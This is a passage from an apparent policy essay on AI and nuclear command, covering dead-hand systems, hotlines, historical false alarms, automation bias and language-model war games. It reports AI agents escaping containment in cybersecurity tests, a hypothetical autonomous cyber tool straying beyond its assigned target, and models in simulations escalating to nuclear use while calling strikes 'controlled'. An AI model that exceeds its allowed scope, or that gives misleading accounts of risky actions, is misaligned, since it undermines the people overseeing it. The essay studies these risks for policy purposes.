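By their accounts, the leadership would switch the system on during a crisis. Sensors would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes of light, shocks in the ground and radiation. If the system detected explosions and had lost contact with the military's General Staff, authority to launch would pass to a small group of officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear forces.

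The journalist David Hoffman found that Soviet officials had considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter and rejected it. This supports the argument from self-interest, because a secretive government that feared a surprise attack still wanted people to take the last step, though no treaty required it. Perimeter may even have reduced the pressure to launch on warning, since a leader confident that retaliation would follow could wait.

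Perimeter also shows how far a government can go towards automation out of fear. If the accounts are accurate, the officers in the bunker would have had little to go on besides sensor data and the loss of contact with Moscow. Because the system was secret, other governments could not assess its safeguards. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on duty. It is not publicly known whether officers still have the final say. The original design relied on fixed rules, and there is no public evidence that Russia has added machine learning.

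#### China

The concern about China comes mostly from changes in its nuclear posture. Satellite images published in 2021 showed hundreds of new missile silos under construction. President Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile attack warning system. The Pentagon infers from these and other developments that China is moving part of its force towards launch on warning.

If that is correct, faster analysis will become more attractive to Chinese leaders. This makes AI in Chinese early warning plausible, but it does not show that China has installed any. The United States could reasonably worry that it has, and China could worry about US systems for the same reason. Neither country's national policy gives the other a way to find out.

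### The proposal for an American dead hand

Self-interest does not always favour human control. In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who had both worked in the US Air Force's nuclear education programmes, argued that the United States needed its own version of Perimeter, which is often called the "dead hand". This was roughly a proposal to give more of the decision to a computer.

Some proponents of automating US nuclear retaliation argue that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and submarine attacks could leave too little warning for the existing launch sequence. They suggest an AI system with response decisions set in advance, which would detect an attack, decide and direct the nuclear forces fast enough to guarantee retaliation. An enemy would have less reason to try to kill the president, they argue, if it knew that this would not prevent a response.

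The proposal appeared to delegate more to the machine than Perimeter did. The Soviet system was designed to act only after explosions and left the final step to officers, whereas the proposed system could act on its own assessment of an incoming attack. People would still choose the responses beforehand, as Lowther and McGiffin could point out, but a president who approves a plan in peacetime cannot know whether a warning years later will be true.

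The replies were mostly hostile. In September 2019 Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI center, said that he supported military AI as strongly as anyone, but that nuclear command and control was the one area where he hesitated. Luke O'Brien argued against building an American dead hand. The most obvious practical objection is that US submarines at sea can already retaliate after an attack on Washington. If the difficulty is getting an order to them, the United States could protect more communications links and more of the people who may lawfully succeed the president, without letting a computer decide whether an attack is real.

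The US government did not adopt the proposal, and the posture review three years later committed it to keeping a human in the loop. That outcome supports those who trust national policy. But McGiffin and Lowther renewed their case in 2024. A year later, Lin wrote that no serious proposal had emerged to entrust a computer with the decision to launch. He may have meant that no government had seriously considered one, or that decisions set in advance are still made by people. But McGiffin and Lowther are specialists in nuclear deterrence, and the problem that prompted their proposal, shrinking decision time, remains.

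A leader might also give up some control to make nuclear threats more believable. Such threats are often hard to believe because carrying one out could lead to the destruction of the leader's own country. If a machine would carry out the threat automatically, the leader's reluctance would no longer matter, and an opponent might take the threat more seriously. In *Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in a survey experiment with members of the British parliament and the public. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in which Moscow threatened a nuclear strike on NATO countries, including the United Kingdom, if they came to Estonia's aid. Participants found the threat more credible and were more likely to back down when it relied on an automated system.

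The participants' answers show what a Russian leader might hope to gain from building such a system, but because they were reacting to an imagined crisis, the answers cannot show whether that leader would accept the risk. A government trying to use this effect would have to make public that it had given up some control, as North Korea did when it published its 2022 law.

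## The case for limited measures among the nuclear powers

National policies leave each nuclear-armed state unsure what the others are doing, and all nine might stay out of a treaty. Some researchers therefore favour a few modest agreements among these states, each addressing one way AI could start or worsen a nuclear crisis. They think a small commitment that the United States, China and Russia keep would do more good than a treaty those three countries reject.

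Recent history offers some support for limited measures. New START has expired, but the 1988 agreement on announcing missile launches remains in force. Announcing a test requires little of a government and makes the other side less likely to mistake the test for an attack.

*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania research centre Perry World House, treats Cold War arms control as a poor model for a world with three major nuclear powers. It sees more room for cooperation on AI and nuclear weapons than on many other nuclear questions, because concern about AI has already brought governments together. In response to the objection that AI changes too quickly for any agreement to keep up, it argues that the pace of military adoption is what matters, and that armed forces adopt AI slowly enough for an agreement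 to stay relevant for years. This argument is more convincing for launch systems, which take years to replace, than for cyber tools, which a military can update in days.

### Bringing in the other nuclear powers

The easiest step would be to persuade more governments to join the Biden–Xi statement on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp had argued for such a commitment before the two presidents met, and told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that the statement was a "valuable first step". In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, republished in 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, they argued that well-designed AI systems could improve early warning and help a country's forces survive a first strike. A commitment that covers only the final decision would still allow those uses.

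Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) want all the nuclear-armed states to make the promise, along with allies they might consult before using nuclear weapons. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, think the P5 already accept the principle as an unwritten norm. They quote Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, who said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". His statement falls short of a promise because "currently" leaves the future open. Pakistan has gone further by endorsing the 2024 REAIM blueprint, which includes human control of nuclear decisions, and India has made a similar statement. North Korea would be the hardest state to bring in because of its law on automatic strikes.

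A wider statement would address the danger that a leader hands the launch decision to a machine, and rivals' fear that this has already happened. It would not cover a model that gives the leader a false warning. SIPRI suggests addressing that risk by returning to the sentence on "informing and executing" nuclear decisions that the United States dropped from its 2023 Political Declaration. Su and colleagues attribute the deletion to doubts among non-nuclear states, some of whose officials feared that endorsing human control might legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons. That objection would matter less in an agreement that only nuclear-armed states had to sign.

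Su and colleagues also propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. The ban might have to cover every autonomous platform that can carry nuclear as well as conventional weapons, because otherwise a state could claim that a nuclear-capable drone was conventional. They believe no autonomous nuclear system is in operation yet, which makes this a good time to act. But Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and the ban could require Moscow to give it up.

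### Keeping people in charge of cyberattacks on nuclear command

A country can keep firm control of its own nuclear weapons and still cause a nuclear crisis by interfering with another country's. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai addressed this problem in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026). Both have taken part in an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University began in October 2019. The dialogue had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from CISS, the Tsinghua centre that co-hosts the dialogue. Participants found early on that they lacked common definitions, so they wrote a shared glossary of AI terms (Brookings,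 2025).

Sisson proposes that only humans should be able to initiate an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, she reasons that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country under attack might be unable to tell whether the attack was ordered or accidental. Jiang would draw explicit red lines against AI attacking nuclear command systems autonomously or deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons. He also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare.

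Sisson's rule would still allow a president to order a cyberattack on Chinese nuclear command, so it is weaker than the ban on disruptive AI-enabled attacks that officials reportedly discussed before the Shenzhen summit. It is also easier to accept, because neither military would have to give up an option it may want in a war.

Autonomy is a particular concern in cyber operations. Just Security observes that decades of such operations between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, partly because human operators controlled them and calibrated them carefully. An autonomous agent might not show the same restraint. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) notes, in a link to related research, that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed in summer 2026 that AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations. These were companies'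 tests of their own agents rather than military operations, but a military tool could exceed its limits in a similar way.

The pledge has a partial precedent in the 1989 Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities between the United States and the Soviet Union. It required each side to take measures against harmful interference with the other's command and control networks when their forces operated near each other in peacetime. Su and colleagues suggest this agreement and the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea as models for rules on how AI-enabled forces behave. Such rules might apply, for example, to AI that tracks another country's missile submarines, because a government that fears losing its submarines might feel pressure to launch their missiles early.

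### A line for AI incidents

Jiang also wants a dedicated US–China military hotline for AI incidents. One government could use it to tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, before the other treated it as a deliberate attack. The hotline is meant to keep a government from responding to a malfunction based on a wrong guess about who ordered the operation, though it would not prevent the malfunction itself.

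Su and colleagues make a similar proposal and point out that the United States and Russia agreed on a communications link for cyber activities in 2013. They think an AI line would be especially useful between India and Pakistan. During the conflict of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which carry AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming BrahMos was nuclear. That is too short for a phone call to help, but a line could help earlier, if a drone had crossed the border by mistake, or afterwards, while leaders were deciding how to respond.

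The United States and China announced an official channel for AI incidents in September. The remaining work is to settle practical details, such as which incidents to report, who answers at night and what a first message should contain.

### Exchanges, exercises and barriers

In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI*, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler recommend working-level talks in which specialists from both governments would settle how to carry out a commitment to human control. They also suggest that the two militaries discuss what should happen after specific accidents, such as an AI system launching a cyberattack on the wrong target or one country's autonomous ship colliding with the other's. Officers who have already discussed such an accident are less likely to assume the worst when it happens.

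Exchanging doctrine would address a slower problem. A military that believes its rival is automating its nuclear forces has a reason to automate its own. Su and colleagues suggest that governments tell each other which features of AI systems they find destabilising, and publish national declarations on how they intend to use AI in nuclear forces. The declarations could be false or vague, but a government would at least have to explain any visible departure from its own.

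Safety practice may be easier to share because a government can describe how it tests a system without revealing the results. The United States has reviewed its nuclear forces for ways a weapon might be used by accident or without authority, in what specialists call a fail-safe review. Su and colleagues want any future review to consider failures of AI models. In a policy brief published by the European Leadership Network in October 2025, Julia Berghofer argues that France and the United Kingdom could advance such reviews separately or together. Perry World House adds that the standards and tests for commercial AI are already partly public, so negotiators could refer to them without exposing a classified programme.

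Joint exercises would show whether these measures work. In a tabletop exercise, US and Chinese officers could receive the same fictional report of a malfunctioning AI system, decide separately what to do, and then compare their decisions. They would not need to use real command software. If one team held back while the other raised its alert level, the governments would have found a misunderstanding at little risk.

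Another proposal is to hold technical talks on barriers between AI systems and launch functions, which Kimball calls "firebreaks". Engineers could, for example, put AI on a network that receives data from the command system but has no physical means of sending anything back. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, technology companies committed to stop developing or deploying a model if its risks became intolerable, a commitment often described as a kill switch. Su and colleagues suggest adapting it for nuclear command. A shutdown mechanism there would carry its own risk, because an enemy who found it might try to block a legitimate order. Governments would therefore probably keep their designs secret and discuss principles, such as never giving an AI system write access to the network that carries launch orders.

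### A mistake in a warning network

A hypothetical incident, with illustrative times, shows how much the hotline and the cyber pledge could change. The United States and China are in a crisis over Taiwan. The US military is using an autonomous cyber tool to watch the computers that manage Chinese naval supplies. The tool's operators don't know that one of those computers shares a password with a server that relays radar data to China's early-warning headquarters. The tool has instructions to follow useful connections.

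At minute 0, the tool uses the password to enter the server. At minute 4, its scanning overloads the server, and headquarters loses the data from one radar. Chinese security software detects the intruder at minute 6 and disconnects the server. By minute 15, duty officers have told their superiors that the United States may be attacking the warning network. US operators notice at minute 20 that the tool has left its assigned target, and they shut it down.

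| Minute | Without a hotline | With a hotline |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | US commanders start discussing whether to admit the mistake | A US duty officer reports an accident and sends details that help China find the tool |
| 35 | China moves mobile missiles out of their bases as a precaution | Chinese technicians find the tool and confirm that it is inactive |
| 50 | US satellites detect the missiles moving, and US forces raise their alert level | China keeps its missiles in their bases and restores the radar data |
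| 180 | The US embassy delivers an explanation | The United States sends a first account of the cause |

Nuclear war is still unlikely in the version without a hotline, because China has a policy of not using nuclear weapons first and nobody has detected a missile. But by minute 50 China and the United States have both raised their readiness, and China has lost the use of a radar. If a Chinese satellite mistakenly reported a launch, Chinese officers would have less independent data to check the report against, and they would already suspect that the United States had blinded the radar on purpose.

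In the version with a hotline, the outcome depends on what the US message contains. A government preparing a real attack would also claim that the intrusion was an accident, so a bare apology would do little to persuade China. Details that Chinese technicians could check would be more persuasive, but they would expose the tool and the route it took. US commanders might take longer than five minutes to decide whether to reveal them. Agreeing in advance on which facts to include in a first message would save some of that time.

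The cyber pledge takes effect earlier. To keep it, the United States would have to design its tools either to recognise nuclear command networks or to stop at any network they could not identify and request a person's permission. A tool built to stop would do so at minute 0, an operator would refuse the request a few minutes later, and China would never lose its radar data. A tool built to recognise nuclear command networks might fail to recognise the relay server, because nothing marks it as part of the warning system. The pledge would then have prevented nothing, although the United States could add in its message at minute 25 that the intrusion broke an American rule.

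A hotline also works at human speed. If the Chinese security software had launched a counterattack by itself at minute 6, the US message would have come 19 minutes too late. Jiang warns of this kind of exchange, in which one country's automatic defence looks like an attack to the other. According to CNAS (2021), researchers in both countries have worried for years that AI could speed up warfare beyond human control. Sisson's rule would help if it also required a person to approve counterattacks on nuclear command and important infrastructure. It would still not cover automated attacks on other military networks.

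### Would Beijing answer?

In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take calls from their US counterparts about the suspected spy balloon over the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in The Straits Times, doubts the value of the existing US–China military crisis line for this reason. Junior officers have little freedom to act on their own, and she writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer".

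This is a serious objection to any measure that depends on a conversation. In the imaginary incident, a call that rings unanswered at minute 25 leaves China with no more information than it would have without a hotline. A new line under the same rules would probably fail the same way.

An incident line could pass on a warning without needing an answer. The American and Chinese governments could agree that the first message would be in writing and that the receiving officer would only have to acknowledge and forward it. Chinese leaders could take as long as they liked to reply. Their officers would already have the technical details, and the leaders would see the American explanation before deciding whether to move missiles. This would not help if an officer were afraid to forward an embarrassing message, or if the leaders thought it was a trick. Regular test messages in peacetime would reveal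 whether officers were forwarding them, but only experience of accurate messages could reduce the leaders' suspicion.

Freeman's objection applies less to the cyber pledge because each side can carry it out without the other answering a phone. But Stokes and Remler, who favour talks, acknowledge that China has complied poorly with earlier bilateral commitments, including a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity. The argument that modest measures are worth having because states keep them may therefore not hold here. Still, a US decision to keep a person in charge of such attacks would reduce the danger from American tools even if China did nothing.

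### Progress on paper

Critics also fear that governments will sign small agreements, claim credit and keep putting AI into nuclear forces. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* made a version of this argument weeks after the Biden–Xi statement (Saltini and Pan, 2024). Su and colleagues quote Saltini and Pan's view that such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and a framework for governing the systems. SIPRI's researchers accept much of this and write that principles need practical measures alongside them.

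Events since the Biden–Xi statement give the critics some support. The agreement had taken a year of diplomacy, according to Stokes and Remler, but little followed when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. China raised AI as a general area for cooperation, and the two sides did not discuss it in depth. By March 2026, US Strategic Command was describing AI as integral to its mission. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the Biden White House, discusses why the Biden–Xi statement is only a starting point.

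None of this shows that the statement made integration easier, or that Washington and Beijing would have accepted something stricter without it. The Cold War record is also mixed. The 1963 hotline did not slow the growth of the US and Soviet arsenals, but it did not prevent further steps and may have made them easier. In 1971 the two governments agreed to improve the hotline and, on the same day, concluded the agreement on accidental war.

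The proposals also differ in how easily a government could use them for show. Leaders can reaffirm human control at every summit without changing any software, so the proposal to extend the Biden–Xi statement deserves the most suspicion. A working hotline would be harder to fake if each side sent a weekly test message and recorded how long the other took to acknowledge it. Supporters of limited measures could ask for a schedule of such tests and a date for the first working-level meeting before giving any government credit for a new declaration.

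## Whether a human decision at the end is enough protection

The Biden–Xi statement and most national policies mainly protect the leader's final decision. A leader could follow them and still order a launch because of a false warning or bad advice, as the earlier example of a warning model showed.

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI systems could amplify the blind spots in human judgement, speed up escalation and flood decision-makers with information during a crisis. Shanahan thinks a ban on automated launch authority is relatively easy to write, because people understand that danger well. He finds AI's hidden influence on what leaders believe much harder to control.

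There is still a good case for leaving the final decision to a human. Lin writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that wisdom, compassion and mercy have a role in nuclear decisions, and that people who don't fear nuclear war are probably not the best people to make them. A frightened president might hold back even when every screen shows an attack. How much protection that gives depends partly on how often a convincing false alarm reaches the president.

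### Four false alarms

| Date and country | What failed | Who caught it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, United States | Training data entered NORAD's live warning computers and appeared as a large Soviet attack | Officers who checked with the satellite and radar operators, who saw no missiles | About six minutes |
| 3 June 1980, United States | A faulty computer chip inserted false missile counts into warning messages | Duty officers who noticed that the displays disagreed and the sensors had detected nothing | A few minutes |
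| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | Satellites mistook sunlight reflected off high clouds for the launch of five US missiles | Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre near Moscow | A few minutes for Petrov to report a false alarm; roughly 15 more for the radars to confirm it |
| 25 January 1995, Russia | Radar crews had not received Norway's notice of a scientific rocket, which looked like a submarine-launched missile | Officers who tracked the rocket and saw that it was not heading for Russia | Under ten minutes, by most accounts |

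Only the 1995 alarm appears to have reached a head of state. President Boris Yeltsin opened a link through his command briefcase and consulted his military chiefs while officers tracked the rocket. In the other three cases, people lower in the chain of command stopped the alarm before any leader had to decide. A pledge that covers only the final decision would let a government replace all of those people with software.

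In 1979, US fighter jets took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without President Jimmy Carter. The officers found the mistake because they could ask people whose information had not passed through the affected computer. Lin's view that an AI would have treated the training data as real therefore holds only if the AI got its data from that computer. A model connected directly to the satellites and radars would have received data showing no attack, as their operators did. The incident is a better argument for keeping an independent source of information than for or against using AI.

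The 1980 alarm is a better case for automation. Bomber crews started their engines, but the number of missiles on the displays kept changing in ways that made no sense. Agahi suggests that AI could recognise unusual sensor readings caused by faulty equipment. The same approach might have flagged the changing missile counts, although a simple fixed rule probably could have too. Engineers traced the fault to the chip after it recurred three days later. An error in a machine-learning model would be harder to trace because there may be no broken part to find.

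Petrov later gave several reasons for his judgement in 1983. Five missiles were too few for a surprise attack, the ground radars had not confirmed the launch, and he did not fully trust the new satellite system. The first reason required understanding why a country would attack. Agahi warns that AI may lack such political and military context, though a current language model could probably produce Petrov's argument if asked. His distrust of the system is harder to preserve, because an officer has less reason to doubt a warning model that has been right for ten years, even on the day it is wrong.

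It is uncertain how close the 1983 alarm came to causing a war. Petrov could not launch anything himself, his superiors would have looked for radar confirmation, and much of the story comes from his own recollections.

No sensor malfunctioned in 1995. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. Software that compared radar tracks with launch notices could have identified the rocket at once if someone had entered the notice. Yeltsin's restraint is encouraging, but he was looking at one rocket whose path soon became clear. His behaviour is weak evidence of what a president would do if a warning system showed hundreds of missiles.

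People caught all four false alarms, but any list of known cases would probably look similar. A missed alarm might have started a nuclear war, and governments may have kept other incidents secret. The cases show how people caught particular errors, but not how often people would miss one.

### Whether people would still question the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could revise their answers after advice from a human or an AI system.

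Participants who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were more likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most experience. The results also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident people were in themselves, and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

This suggests that training could reduce automation bias, but that a short course might make it worse. The participants were ordinary adults, not military officers, and nobody would die if they misidentified an aircraft, so the experiment cannot provide an error rate for a warning crew.

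There is some evidence from combat that a human decision is not always enough. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, fired, and killed both airmen. The Tornado's identification signal had apparently failed, so the crew lacked a second source that might have corrected the computer. The Patriot used older automation, not a language model, but trained people made the final decision.

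Agahi cites a more recent case from the war in which the US military used AI to help find targets in Iran. On 28 February 2026, a strike hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi treats the strike as a warning against acting on AI-generated assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. The original error may have been in the intelligence itself, so the case is weaker evidence of automation bias than the Patriot shooting. But it shows why faster analysis can be dangerous if it leaves less time for checking.

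People can also trust a machine too little. Saltini and Pan point out that operators might reject a sound output and hesitate when speed is critical. When the output is a warning of nuclear attack, hesitating is usually the safer mistake, because the warning is much more likely to be false than true. But a military that bought the software to save time might see hesitation as a problem and train its officers not to hesitate.

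Tong Zhao of Princeton University, quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time*, said military planners may have stronger incentives to rely on AI when they have extremely little time. Shanahan says an adversary could exploit planners' trust in AI by fabricating statements from leaders or manipulating the indicators analysts watch for signs of attack.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

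A warning model reports what is happening, but a decision-support tool might also recommend what to do. Most public evidence on what such a tool would recommend comes from war games in which language models play national leaders.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games totaling 329 turns at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move first.

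#### What the 95% counts

Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller weapons aimed at military targets, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). A reader of the Common Dreams headline might wrongly conclude that the models chose nuclear weapons in 95% of their decisions. The remaining game was apparently one that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

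The paper also reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and threats, in 95% of games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the signalling figure in its headline and the figure for nuclear use further down, in a quotation from Payne.

The figure for tactical use may be too high. Payne gave every action a score that the models could not see. A limited nuclear strike scored 450, and the paper counts any action at 450 or above as use. But two of the actions above that level, with scores of 850 and 950, were threats to destroy cities, so a model that jumped straight to one of them would be counted as having used a nuclear weapon. Payne notes that states made strategic threats three times before either side crossed the tactical threshold, though some of those games may have included real strikes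 later.

The simulation also included accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear levels, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with one up to three steps higher, which could turn a threat into a strike. Three games reached full strategic nuclear war, two of them because an accident raised GPT-5.2's choice of a lower action to the maximum. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne's totals for the models include these accidental moves. The objection is fair, and separate totals would be more informative. But accidents are unlikely to explain the general pattern of escalation, since Claude reached a score of exactly 850 in ten of its 14 games.

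#### Deadlines and objectives

Payne's most relevant result for nuclear command is that GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in every game with a deadline, but in only 17% of games without one. It lost every game it played against another model without a deadline, and won 75% of games with a deadline. Someone who had tested it only without a deadline might have recommended it as a cautious adviser. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the results cannot completely separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

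The wording of a model's reasoning might also falsely reassure a president. In one game, GPT-5.2 proposed several nuclear strikes and called the move "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". But opponents in the tournament backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions, and more often held firm or escalated further.

The games encouraged escalation. A player gained territory by acting more aggressively than its opponent, and won outright by gaining enough. In one scenario, players were warned that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. Payne finds it alarming that no model chose any of the eight available concessions, but conceding would have moved a player towards defeat.

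*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a different result from a game about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries. When the AI players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side more tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives may cause escalation more than the models' dispositions do.

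League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players could write their own moves instead of picking from a list. They concede they don't know which difference from Payne's design mattered. Other analysts blame the training data, which contains far more writing about threats and deterrence than about de-escalation. If League and Dawson are right, a military could make its AI adviser more aggressive just by giving it an ambitious goal.

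Earlier experiments had raised similar concerns about older models. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models running simulated countries and found that all five tended to escalate, in rare cases to nuclear use. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis. The models agreed with the experts on many points, but they could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario.

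#### A war game is not a test of NC3

One obvious objection is that no government plans to run its nuclear forces this way. The models in these games were commercial products playing presidents, with no radar data to assess, no officers to question them and no real country at stake. Payne agrees that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", as he told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He is concerned that models already advise human strategists and will do so more often as they improve.

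The reply is right that neither 95% nor any other figure from these games estimates the chance of a real nuclear launch. Newer versions have also already replaced the models that Payne tested. The games are more useful as a warning about testing, because they suggest that a model's advice can change sharply with a deadline, an objective or a list of options. A military that tests a tool under one set of conditions should not assume it will behave the same way under another.

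Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no war game involving language models should inform plans, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In open-ended games, a model may decide both what a player attempts and what happens as a result, so an error can become part of the simulated world. Matlin would use the games to look for failures in AI advisers. His rule would delay the Heritage Foundation's plan to study escalation with language models, at least until someone produced a convincing safety case.

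A more direct experiment would test serving warning officers on realistic false alarms, giving only some of the officers an AI adviser, and compare how many alarms each group recognized as false. No nuclear-armed state has published such an experiment.

### A limit on the risk of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan consider pledges of human control inadequate without benchmarks. In their War on the Rocks article, they proposed that governments agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental nuclear launch and design their systems, with or without AI, to stay below it.

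The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power stations. US regulators used to focus on requiring particular safety features. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study mapped the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimated how likely each was. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark that the chance of a large release of radioactive material should be less than one in a million per year of reactor operation. Engineers can choose how to meet it. The commission compares this to requiring that a skydiver's parachute open above 5,000 feet, whether by a rip-cord or an automatic device.

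For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest that states first agree that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use. States could then set a numerical target, such as a risk of accidental launch below one in ten million per year.

To check a design against the target, analysts would draw an event tree. It starts with a fault, such as an AI model inventing threat data, and branches at each safeguard. Another system might correct the data, or an operator might check it against the original sensor readings. If both safeguards fail, the false threat becomes the basis for a strike recommendation. Analysts would multiply the probabilities along that path, do the same for other possible faults, and add up the results.

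#### An illustrative calculation

The numbers below are invented. A "miss" means that nobody, including the president, catches a serious false alarm, and a mistaken launch follows.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Serious false alarms per year | 0.1, or one every ten years | 0.05, or one every 20 years |
| Chance that people miss one | 0.1% | 1% |
| Risk of a mistaken launch per year | 1 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
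| Risk over 30 years | About 0.3% | About 1.5% |

In this example, AI halves the number of false alarms but makes a mistaken launch five times as likely. The break-even miss rate is 0.2%, so the AI makes the country safer only if people using it miss fewer than one false alarm in 500. More generally, halving the number of false alarms offsets at most a doubling of the miss rate. To offset a miss rate of 1%, the AI would have to eliminate 90% of the false alarms.

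AI could also reduce both the number of false alarms and the share that officers miss. If it halved the alarms and helped officers catch more of the rest, so that the miss rate fell to 0.05%, the yearly risk would drop to 1 in 40,000. Estimating the risk requires both numbers, so a developer who reports only a fall in false alarms has left out the miss rate. The calculation does not predict which outcome is more likely.

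There are two reasons besides automation bias to expect the miss rate to rise. Good software would first remove the obvious false alarms, such as those from a chip that sends impossible numbers, so the remaining alarms would look more convincing. Officers would also get less practice. If a serious alarm came once every 20 years, many would finish their careers without seeing one.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that a system misses a real attack, which is one reason militaries want better warning. It also leaves out nuclear use that grows out of a conventional war, which Lin considers much more likely than a nuclear attack out of nowhere. In such a war, the final human decision may provide more protection, because leaders would usually have more time than during a missile warning.

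#### Why the real numbers are hard to find

Even without AI, the hypothetical system is a thousand times riskier than Saltini and Pan's suggested limit of one in ten million. If a serious false alarm occurs once every ten years, people would have to recognize all but one in a million as false to meet that limit.

The historical record is too small to establish a rate that low. Even if the four alarms described above were a fair sample, catching all four would be statistically compatible with a miss rate of about 50%. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%, a government would need about 3,000 alarms in a row without a miss, which would take about 30,000 years at one alarm every ten years.

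Reactor engineers also have few major accidents to study, so they estimate the failure rates of individual parts. That is harder in nuclear command because people are some of the most important parts of the system. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these techniques have limits in dealing with human and organisational factors, and in the example above a human factor determines whether AI helps or harms.

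Safeguards may also fail together. Suppose a backup system and an operator each miss one error in a hundred. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same error in one case in 10,000. But if the operator relies on the backup system's display, both could miss it in almost one case in a hundred, and an event tree that treated their failures as independent would underestimate the rate of missed errors by a factor of up to 100. Shanahan doubts that any current model or simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis.

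Saltini and Pan accept that governments may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, or may decide that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think trying to quantify it would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. They don't discuss the danger that a government could choose favourable assumptions and use a precise-looking number to justify a system it already wanted.

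Their first goal, that AI should not add to the risk, is more practical than the numerical limit because a government could test it by running the same simulated false alarms with crews who have the AI and crews who don't. About 300 drills without a miss would rule out a miss rate of 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out the break-even rate of 0.2% would take about 1,500, which is a lot but possible for a large military over several years.

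The drills would have to feel real, because officers who know they are being tested may check the machine more carefully than usual. But realistic drills could also cause a false alarm, as training data that looked like an attack did in 1979.

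## Whether a limit could be defined and verified

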